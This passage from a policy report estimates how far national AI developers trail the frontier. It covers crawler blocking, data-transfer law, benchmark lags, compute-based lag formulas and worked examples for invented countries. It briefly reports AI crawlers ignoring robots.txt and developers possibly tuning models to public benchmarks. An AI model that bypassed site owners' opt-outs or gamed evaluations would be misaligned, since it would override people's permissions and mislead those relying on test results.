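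Blocking and evasion both appear to have grown since then. BuzzStream, a marketing-software company, found in late 2025 that 79% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. TollBit, which sells paid access for crawlers, reported that AI crawlers ignored robots.txt in 13% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit gains customers if publishers worry about crawlers ignoring robots.txt, so its figures need independent checking.

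In the frontier example, losing 5% of the text would raise reducible loss by about 1% under the corrected Chinchilla constants, with model size unchanged, and losing 45% would raise it by about 12%. Having a tenth of the compute would raise it by about 50%.

These figures weight every token equally, although blocked sites probably have better text than average. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested how opt-outs affect performance by training models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that opt out. General knowledge hardly changed, but performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine fell when major publishers were missing. Frontier models need more text than these small models, so they might lose more.

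### Does blocking hurt newcomers most?

A company that copied news sites in 2022 keeps those pages even if the sites later block its crawler, while one that starts in 2026 finds many of the sites closed. Established developers can also pay for access. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues put the cost of American licensing deals at millions to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

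Newcomers can still get most of the older text, because Common Crawl and others published it before the blocking began. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute needs about 5.3 trillion tokens, and FineWeb, a public collection of filtered English web text, has about 15 trillion. Blocking therefore does little to limit a developer that small. It limits newcomers more if they need recent news or specialist material, because many sites now block Common Crawl's crawler too.

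Website blocking probably hurts newcomers more than established developers, but this disadvantage is probably smaller than their disadvantage in compute. Blocking mostly restricts data from particular websites, wherever the developer works. It belongs in a national forecast only when the country's law makes opt-outs binding on its developers, or when much of the text in the country's language comes from a few publishers that refuse access.

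### Which data can't cross a border?

China limits exports of personal data and "important data", a loosely defined category related to national security and the economy. Depending on the type and amount of data, a company needs a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, as The Next Web's *The next satisfactory standard for data governance may not come from Brussels* explains.

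In 2024 China relaxed these rules. According to Jernite and colleagues, most companies can now export non-sensitive personal data about up to 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures, up from 10,000. Some free-trade zones apply the procedures only to listed types of data. Foreign data that a company brings to China for processing and then sends back is exempt if the company adds no Chinese personal data or important data. China wants to attract foreign customers to its data centres this way.

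These rules apply to data from China, including data that foreign companies collect there. Hinrich Foundation's *How do China's restrictive data policies challenge US technology leadership?* argues that the rules stop foreign companies from combining Chinese data with their worldwide datasets, while domestic companies can use it at scale. For example, Elon Musk said in January 2025 that China wouldn't let Tesla send its driving videos abroad and that the US government wouldn't let it train in China. Tesla used public videos of Chinese streets instead.

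The United States has imposed a similar barrier in the other direction. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers in or controlled by China, Russia and four other countries. The rule covers genomic data on more than 100 people and health or financial records on more than 10,000, even if names have been removed. The rule could slow Chinese developers of medical AI, but it hardly affects language models because it doesn't cover data that is already lawfully public.

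Localization laws go further by requiring companies to keep certain data in the country. Russia, for example, requires them to store its citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. None of these laws does much to keep public web text from foreign developers, so a forecaster should give them little weight for general-purpose models and much more for models for driving, medicine and finance.

### Do transfer rules attract data centres?

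Limits on transfers may also change how many data centres a country has, because companies need somewhere to process data that can't leave the country. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this with records of new data centres between 2010 and 2024. They used a language model to grade each country's law from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (permission needed for every transfer). Canada scored 1, India 2, the EU 4 and China 6. They compared countries that had adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR with countries that hadn't yet.

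| Countries | Change in new data centres a year | Standard error | Relative to the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.83 | 1.25 | +36% |
| Larger economies | +1.20 | 0.34 | +40% |
| Smaller economies | −0.16 | 0.17 | −36% |
| Economies closer to final consumers | +0.61 | 0.24 | +61% |

The result for all countries could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall in smaller economies. The increase in larger economies is much more convincing. Before the laws changed, the two groups had mostly followed similar trends. The laws also had no effect on data centres for cryptocurrency, which don't process personal data.

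This seems to conflict with the finding that European companies bought about 15% less computation after the GDPR. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two by treating a transfer rule as a quota, in which at least a share ω of a company's computing must happen at home. If local computing costs p_L a unit and remote computing costs p_R, the average price is

p = p_R + (p_L − p_R) × ω

When local computing is dearer, a stricter rule raises the average price and the company computes less in total. But it does more of that computing at home. Local computing increases as long as

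p_L / p_R < 1 + (1 − α) / (αω)

where α measures how quickly revenue grows with computing. Suppose α is 0.5, local computing costs 50% more than remote, and the quota rises from 20% to 40%. The company's total computing falls by 16%, while its local computing rises by 68%. The model also implies that the effect should be larger where local computing is cheap, and data-centre construction did increase more in countries with cheaper electricity.

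For AI, the study's main weakness is that it counts data centres rather than measuring their capacity. One extra data centre a year could be a small building full of customer records or a campus like the one in Johor. The study's database also covers large listed companies better than small or state-owned operators. A strict transfer law could therefore justify modestly raising the forecast for a large country's domestic AI capacity, but not the estimate of what its developers can train, since foreign companies may own the new data centres and use them to serve local customers.

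### What have governments delivered?

Some governments try to increase the supply of data. China has the most ambitious programme, run since 2023 by its National Data Administration. Public bodies can authorise specialised companies to process and sell the bodies' data. Commercial users pay fees, but access is free for public-benefit uses. Companies can also trade datasets on exchanges in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen.

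| Programme | What exists | What remains planned or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese data exchanges | More than 5,000 products listed in Shanghai by 2025 | How much of this developers buy for training |
| Chinese register of public data | A national platform, on trial since March 2025 | How complete and usable the local records are |
| Chinese data standards | National plans and pilot zones | More than 30 new standards expected in 2026 |
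| European data spaces | Shared collections in some fields, such as digitised cultural heritage | Most access to health records, from 2029 |
| US National AI Research Resource | Datasets and computing for researchers since 2024 | Whether it helps commercial developers |

The National Data Administration reported that by mid-2025 China had built over 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totaling more than 400 petabytes. That is over 6,000 times the text in the frontier example, so most of it must be images, video, sensor readings or other non-text data. The total doesn't measure how useful the data is or how many developers can get it.

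European data spaces let organisations in the same field share data under common rules, and the data usually stays with whoever holds it. They suit a hospital or manufacturer that wants to share records with selected partners, but they aren't designed to produce one enormous training set. The United States relies more on private deals. Jernite and colleagues note that its Genesis Mission, a programme to use federal scientific data for AI, works through a small group of established partners.

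A forecaster should count a programme only after developers can obtain its data, and only in forecasts for the kinds of model that need it. For example, a collection of factory records may improve a country's robots within a few years without changing its language models.

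## Do compute and data explain how far countries trail the frontier?

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Measurements of how far the best Chinese models trail them range from under two months to over a year, mostly because analysts use different tests.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese score so far and worked out how long ago the leading American model had been at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

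CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that aren't public. These are some of its scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
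|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking exercises | 71% | 32% |

The first two rows alone show almost no gap, but on CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

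Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed". Its evidence was Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the models. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, but many votes concern questions that both models can answer well. The report itself cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena.

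Private tests, whose tasks are unpublished, generally show a longer lag than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 tests and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so this is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, revised its main index in October 2026 to rely more on private tests. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve open-weight models lost 12 to 16 points after the revision, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lost none. However, AI agents write that site's articles, and no person checks them before publication.

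Some developers probably train their models for well-known tests, and some test questions probably leak into training data. But the private tests tend to involve longer or less familiar tasks, so part of the difference may be a real weakness on those tasks.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model tied OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lags the US by six to eight months.

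In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on two indices by finding the American models just above and just below it. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, so it is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness. The ECI is better for comparing general ability, although scaling01 had to calculate K3's score from early results. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

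K3 was also much weaker than the top American models at cyberattacks. It scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test, while they averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. On that index, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before the weights were published. The lag is 52 days if counted to the day K3.1 Pro went on sale. By 3 December, no newer open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

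Other measures from 2026 fall in between. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months and 8 ECI points behind on average since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the same scores can give quite different lags.

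| Source and measure | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | 7 (4–14) |
| CAISI, own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka, index for comparisons over time | Kimi K3.1 Pro at weights release | 2.1 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |

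Four to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of China's lag in general ability for 2026. The shorter figures come from indices that give more weight to the tasks Chinese developers do best.

### A French developer

Mistral is the clearest example outside the two leading countries. Its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, has an ECI of 134.9. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini passed that level in September 2024, nearly eight months earlier. But the lag is very uncertain, because at the bottom of its 90% interval, Medium 3 would be about as good as GPT-4 was in March 2023, more than two years earlier.

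Mistral's best model scored 1,416 on Arena in March 2026. The leading American model had scored 1,405 in February 2025, so Mistral was at most about 13 months behind by that measure.

Mistral released a preview of a much larger model, Large 4, in October 2026. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, with a score of 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 that month. Four Chinese developers also had better open-weight models than Large 4.

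### What lag does compute predict?

Suppose the frontier developer has r times as much compute as a developer in another country, and both use the same methods and equally good data. The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, so L years ago it was 1/g^L of what it is now. The other developer has 1/r of the frontier's present effective compute. It is therefore L years behind when g^L = r, which gives

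lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

By the trade-data count, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, g is 13.5, and the predicted lag is

12 × 1.95 / 2.60 = 9.0 months

Those growth rates are only illustrative. More recent figures suggest slower growth in compute and faster progress in methods. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew about 3.3-fold a year, while the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress include 6-fold and 10-fold. The ratio of 7 is also uncertain, because a lag depends on how much compute developers use for training, not on national totals. The earlier estimate of each country's largest training run gave a ratio of 3.4, or about 10 if China's leading developer controls only 5% of the country's compute.

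| Compute ratio | Compute 4.5×, methods 3× | Compute 3.3×, methods 6× | Compute 3.3×, methods 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 5.6 months | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 18.5 | 15.8 |

Even a hundredfold disadvantage in compute gives a lag of less than two years. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same amount to the lag, about three months at the illustrative growth rates. An error in the ratio therefore has a fairly small effect on the estimated lag.

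### Does the prediction fit?

The measured lag of 4 to 8 months falls within the range of 4 to 11 months given by the first three rows of the table, but almost any plausible result would have. The estimates of algorithmic progress also come partly from the same capability scores used to measure the lag, so the table's lags and the measured lag aren't fully independent.

The history of the lag is somewhat better evidence. In Meta's model families, a tenfold increase in compute added 8 to 15 ECI points. The frontier advanced 6 points a year before September 2024, so a sevenfold compute disadvantage should have meant a lag of 13 to 25 months. At the later pace of 14 points a year, it should mean a lag of 6 to 11 months. The lag was 14 months in May 2024 and has since been much shorter, as the formula predicts when the frontier moves faster and everyone shares the methods that sped it up.

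The formula is much less accurate for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, and that xAI trained Grok 4, released four months earlier, with 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as many. Grok 4 scores only 2.4 points higher. If both models had been trained with the same methods, it should have scored 17 to 31 points higher, and four months of general progress would account for only about five of those points.

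Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute badly. GPT-5 is a more typical comparison. An estimate that is also speculative puts its compute at about 16 times that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies that Kimi would trail by 9 to 13 months. It trailed by about seven, as if Moonshot's methods were two to three and a half times as efficient as OpenAI's.

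The compute ratio roughly predicts how many months a country trails the frontier, but Chinese developers have done better than their training compute would suggest. Differences in public text probably explain little, because Chinese and frontier developers can train on much the same web pages.

### What makes the lag shorter?

Much of the prediction already depends on open publication, because the formula assumes that everyone has the same methods. By the earlier estimate, a completely isolated developer with a tenth of the frontier's staff and chips would be almost 21 months behind. Followers can also skip many failed experiments.

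Distillation may explain why some Chinese models are better than the formula predicts. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers or have the stronger model grade its model's work. According to scaling01, Anthropic has said several times that it traced large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copied answers helped.

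scaling01 proposes an indirect test. American companies block many answers about hacking and biological weapons, so a model that had learned mainly from their answers should be unusually weak in those fields. Kimi K3's poor result on cyberattacks fits this. So does that of GLM-5.2, which was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of its developer's own programming tests but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in AISI's hacking exercises. However, a developer that simply concentrated on popular programming tests would show the same pattern. The test will also be harder to apply to newer models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights.

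Distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier but probably not past it, since the stronger model has to exist first. The developer also needs access to that model, so the lag would probably grow if American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation.

Open-weight models save a developer even more work. A laboratory in Seoul or São Paulo can download Kimi K3 and pay only for further training, which can be enough for a large improvement. K3.1 Pro builds on the same base model as K3, and Maier attributes the difference between them mainly to later training, including much more compute for reinforcement learning.

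Rented chips shorten the lag by lowering the compute ratio. Without the chips that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad, the ratio between the largest runs would be about 5.3 instead of 3.4. At the illustrative growth rates, the lag would rise from 5.6 to 7.7 months. Full enforcement of the November rule on remote access might therefore add about two months to the lag of China's leading developer, if it relies on rented chips as much as other Chinese firms do.

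### What could make it longer?

If leading companies stop publishing their methods, other developers will have to rediscover them. Suppose this delays each improvement by six months for everyone else. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, those developers would need 1.7 times as much compute as the leaders for the same result, and the nine-month lag would grow to 11.5 months.

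Measured lags also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it in April and made a model at about that level, Claude Fable 5, generally available in June. An analyst who counted only general releases would date this level of capability three and a half months late. Chinese companies hold back unfinished models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing.

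AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect, in either direction. If the improvements spread, the lag shrinks because g rises while r stays the same. If they stay secret, the lag grows. Suppose the leader's methods improve tenfold a year and everyone else's threefold, while compute grows 4.5-fold a year for both. A country that starts with equal methods and a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 6 months behind at first, 10 months behind after one year and 14 months behind after two.

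Closed developers may also learn more from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on user feedback could let closed developers pull ahead. An open-weight developer gets no feedback from people who run its model on their own computers.

Forecasters also need to decide which way to measure the lag. All the figures above measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. A ministry usually wants to know how long its own developers will take to reach the present frontier, which depends on their own growth rate. If their effective compute grows 8-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, they will need 11 months rather than nine to make up a sevenfold disadvantage.

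In July, scaling01 made a forecast of this kind. On its current trend, Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Chinese models as a whole, on a slower trend, would reach it in March 2027, after 11 months. Moonshot may have reached it earlier than forecast, since K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, which would mean a lag of only six and a half months. But the forecast and this result use different indices, and K3 had looked much better on Artificial Analysis's main index than on the ECI.

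### Will weaker developers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that differences in compute will eventually matter much less. Their example compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Under a Chinchilla-type law, the difference between their losses after t years is

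A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, α is 0.155, and A is a fitted constant. 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 14 also includes the growth in spending. The developers start out equal, and then the leader pulls ahead. As the leader's loss nears the floor, further compute helps less and less, and the small developer starts to close the gap.

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Difference in loss | Small developer's lag |
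|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) | 19 months |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The last column applies the lag formula to their example. The small developer falls further behind in time even as its loss gets closer to the leader's. This happens because the leader's later progress reduces loss by less and less. Whether the small developer is catching up therefore depends on how much those last reductions matter.

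The best objection is that they may be worth a lot on long tasks. Imagine two models that complete each step of a task correctly 99% and 99.9% of the time:

| Steps in the task | Model with 99% per step | Model with 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A model that makes about a tenth as many errors per step as another can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This advantage depends on the ratio between the error rates, so if both models halve their errors, the difference on a single step halves but the better model can still do tasks about ten times as long. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a developer with a seventh of the compute has about 1.4 times the reducible loss, however close both are to the irreducible minimum.

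The example assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but real agents can often notice and fix errors. Still, CAISI's results closely resemble the example, with almost equal scores on mathematics questions and a large gap on rewriting whole programs.

Gundlach and colleagues tested a version of the objection by converting loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and requiring a model to get several answers right in a row. The leader's advantage lasted longer but peaked lower as the required number of answers grew. They attribute the lower peak partly to the 80% ceiling on scores in their data, which limits even the best model to a 33% chance of getting five answers right in a row.

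They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. In the earlier example, the frontier developer and the one with a tenth of its compute differ in loss by 0.032, so the observer would need only about 80 tokens. A loss difference that looks negligible on a chart can therefore be detected within a paragraph, although it isn't necessarily useful.

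Their historical evidence is mixed. The best cheap models, costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, moved closer to the best models overall. But when they used model size as a rough measure of training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. They also acknowledge that their argument assumes a fixed target, predicting human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn, and a leader that keeps finding new things for its models to learn may never reach the same floor.

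The convergence argument is therefore strongest for short tasks that many models already do well. A small country's developer can expect to match the frontier on routine questions long before it does so on engineering projects that take a month.

### Using models built elsewhere

A country with no AI developers does not lag behind the public frontier if it has unrestricted access to American companies' services, though it may lag in its own language.

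Open-weight models provide a fallback that no foreign company can switch off. By Raschka's figures, in early December anyone with enough chips could run a model about three months behind the best public one. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 35 H100s, though serving a whole population would take many more.

Access to the closed models looked less secure in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is marketing the model to businesses that fear losing access to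 closed AI.

Chinese models may become harder to get as well. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and later open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The rules weren't final in early December.

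A country that lost access to new models could keep running the ones it had already downloaded, but its lag would grow by about a month every month. If it got nothing newer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag would grow from three months in December 2026 to about 15 months by the end of 2027.

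## How should a forecast be adjusted for a particular country?

A forecaster can combine a country's compute, data and methods into one lag by first putting all three in the same unit, which is compute. A shortage of text then counts as an equivalent shortage of compute, and so do weaker methods. The lag formula becomes

lag in months = 12 × ln(r × k / m) / ln(g)

- r is the frontier developer's largest training run divided by that of the country's leading developer.
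- k is the cut in compute that would do as much harm as the country's shortage of data. It is 1 if there is no shortage and 2 if the shortage is as bad as having half the compute.
- m is the efficiency of the country's methods relative to the frontier's. A developer with m = 2 needs half as much compute for the same result.
- g is the yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute.

### Seven steps

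1. Choose which capability to forecast. The formula covers models that the country's own firms train. For models that people can use, the better starting point is what foreign companies sell or give away, and Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. The forecaster also has to decide whether an adapted foreign model counts as domestic.
2. Estimate the largest training run that the leading developer can carry out. A published model or a chip contract is the best evidence. Without either, the forecaster can take a national chip total from a source such as Epoch AI's database of chip imports and work down to one developer. The total itself is far too high, since even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.
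3. Estimate usable data, one kind at a time. For a general-purpose language model, divide the usable text by the compute-optimal number of tokens for the run in step 2, and treat any result above 1 as 1. Text in every language counts, and the developer can use it twice. Health records, driving videos and other specialist data belong in separate forecasts for the models that need them.
4. Subtract only the text that the law puts off limits to the country's own developers. Copyright law depends on where the copying takes place, so a company that trains on rented chips abroad may escape its home country's rules. A data-protection law like the GDPR follows the company.
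5. Convert the remaining shortage into k and calculate the lag. If the question is when the country's developers will reach today's frontier, use the growth of their own effective compute for g.
6. Allow for better or worse methods. A range of 0.5 to 2 for m is a reasonable default. Learning of each improvement six months late would put m at about 0.4 if methods improve sixfold a year, or 0.5 if they improve fourfold, while the earlier comparison of Moonshot with OpenAI implied 2 to 3.5. Epoch AI sees reasons for both: scarce compute pushes developers like DeepSeek towards efficient designs, but richer developers can test whether more ideas work at scale.
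7. State a range, and say which input accounts for most of it.

Public information is enough to do the second step for one South Korean model. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes A.X K1, which the telecoms company SK Telecom trained from scratch with government support. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, so N in the 6ND approximation is 33 billion. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2 × 10^24 operations.

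An estimate based on the chips gives the same result. SK Telecom started with 1,024 Nvidia H200s, expanded to 1,536 and trained for about 73 days. An average of 1,280 chips running at 25% of their 16-bit peak speed would carry out 2 × 10^24 operations in that time. The match is partly luck, because SK Telecom used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak speed is twice as high. The largest publicly known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, or 250 times as many. If methods are equal and g is 20, that ratio implies a lag of about 22 months.

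### Converting lost data into lost compute

Suppose a developer plans a compute-optimal model and then loses some of its training text. It still has the same compute, so it trains a larger model on the remaining text. If a fraction d of the text remains, the model becomes 1/d times as large.

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the size term makes up 51.3% of the reducible loss at the best split and the data term 48.7%. The larger model shrinks the size term and the missing text increases the data term, so the reducible loss is multiplied by

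0.513 × d^0.348 + 0.487 × d^(−0.366)

With half the text, this gives 0.513 × 0.786 + 0.487 × 1.289 = 1.031, a 3.1% increase. Reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.178), where C is compute, so k is 1.031^(1/0.178), or about 1.19. Losing half the text therefore raises reducible loss as much as losing 16% of the compute. With a tenth of the text, the sum is 0.513 × 0.449 + 0.487 × 2.322 = 1.361, and k is about 5.6.

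The last column of the table below gives the added lag when effective compute grows 20-fold a year. The tokens per parameter are calculated from an assumed starting ratio of 20.

| Share of text remaining | Tokens per parameter | Increase in reducible loss | Equivalent loss of compute | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 0.07% | 0.4% | half a day |
| 75% | 11 | 0.5% | 3% | 4 days |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 16% | 3 weeks |
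| 25% | 1.3 | 13% | 49% | 2.7 months |
| 10% | 0.2 | 36% | 82% | 6.9 months |

Small cuts cost little because the best split is the bottom of a valley. If a developer keeps its compute fixed and moves slightly away from that split, the gain from a larger model almost cancels the harm from less text. Further up the side of the valley, the harm grows much faster than the gain. For moderate cuts, a good approximation is

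ln(k) ≈ (α + β)/2 × (ln d)² ≈ 0.36 × (ln d)²

Because of the square, halving the text twice adds nearly four times as much lag as halving it once.

Losing 26% of the text raises reducible loss by only 0.6% if the developer can enlarge its model. The earlier figure of 6% was for a fixed model size.

The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. The other published exponents compared earlier give values of k between 3.8 and 6.8 for a tenth of the text. A bigger problem is that researchers have used almost no models with as few as 0.2 tokens per parameter to fit the law. Besiroglu's team left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some runs in that group had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, and nobody knows why. A forecaster should therefore treat 5.6 as closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

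### Three hypothetical countries

Arden, Belmora and Cairn are invented countries with invented figures. In each example, the frontier developer's largest run takes 5 × 10^26 operations. Effective compute at the frontier grows 20-fold a year (g = 20), with a plausible range of 13.5 to 33. The central value fits compute growing 3.3-fold a year and methods improving sixfold, or compute growing fivefold and methods improving fourfold. Fivefold is Epoch AI's longer-run figure for annual compute growth in the largest language models since 2020 (90% interval, four to six). Each country's methods equal the frontier's in the central case, with the default range of 0.5 to 2 times that level.

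Arden has a lot of compute and a strict privacy law. The frontier's largest run is about four times as large as the largest that Arden's leading developer can carry out, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 6. The developer's run needs about 18 trillion tokens. Without the law, the developer would have just enough text, but the law removes about a quarter of it, though the share could be anywhere from nothing to half. Arden lags the frontier by 5.7 months, and the law accounts for about four days of that. If the developer had started with 25 trillion usable tokens, the law would have added nothing to the lag.

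Belmora has a billion people but little compute. The largest frontier training run uses 100 times as much compute as Belmora's largest, though the ratio could be anywhere from 30 to 300, because foreign companies own many of the chips in the country and outsiders don't know how many a local developer can use. Belmora's run needs only 3.8 trillion tokens, about a quarter of FineWeb, a public collection of English text, so the country already has enough text and its large population doesn't shorten the 18-month lag. Training on more text with the same compute would require a smaller model and increase the loss. Ten times the compute would cut the lag by nine months, and FineWeb would still contain enough text.

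Cairn has a small language and rents its chips abroad. It can pay for 10^25 operations, which cost about $25 million at $2.25 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. The compute ratio is therefore 50. It could fall to 25 if the government doubled the budget, or rise to 500 if new export rules left Cairn with only a tenth of the chips. The run needs 5.3 trillion tokens, nearly all of which must come from other languages. In the central case, Cairn uses foreign text freely and trails by 15.7 months. If it could use only text in its own language or text it had licensed, and this came to a tenth of what it needed, the lag would grow by about seven months.

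The table changes one input at a time across its range and gives the resulting lag in months.

| Input that changes | Arden | Belmora | Cairn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 5.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| Compute ratio | 4.5–7.3 | 13.6–22.8 | 12.9–24.9 |
| Usable text | 5.6–6.2 | no change | 15.7–22.6 |
| Methods | 2.9–8.4 | 15.7–21.2 | 12.9–18.4 |
| Growth at the frontier | 4.9–6.5 | 15.8–21.2 | 13.4–18.0 |
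| All four together | 3–9 | 12–24 | 11–28 |

Methods matter most for Arden, and compute matters most for Belmora and Cairn. The bottom row combines the four differences on each side of the central estimate by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This rough method treats each range as an 80% interval and the inputs as independent. It doesn't remove errors that all three forecasts share, such as a wrong value for g.

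Cairn's language hardly affects how far its developer lags behind foreign ones, even on tests in that language, because foreign developers face the same shortage of text. A large private archive could put Cairn's developer ahead on local subjects.

For both Belmora and Cairn, the choice in the first step matters more than any number in the table. Either country could adapt an open-weight model that is only about three months behind the best public one, and the result would be far better than anything it could train from scratch. If an adapted foreign model counts as domestic, Cairn's lag could fall from nearly 16 months to a few. CNAS counts 21 state-backed projects that train smaller models from scratch, but most countries with model projects adapt an open-weight one. Of the 25 projects that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama.

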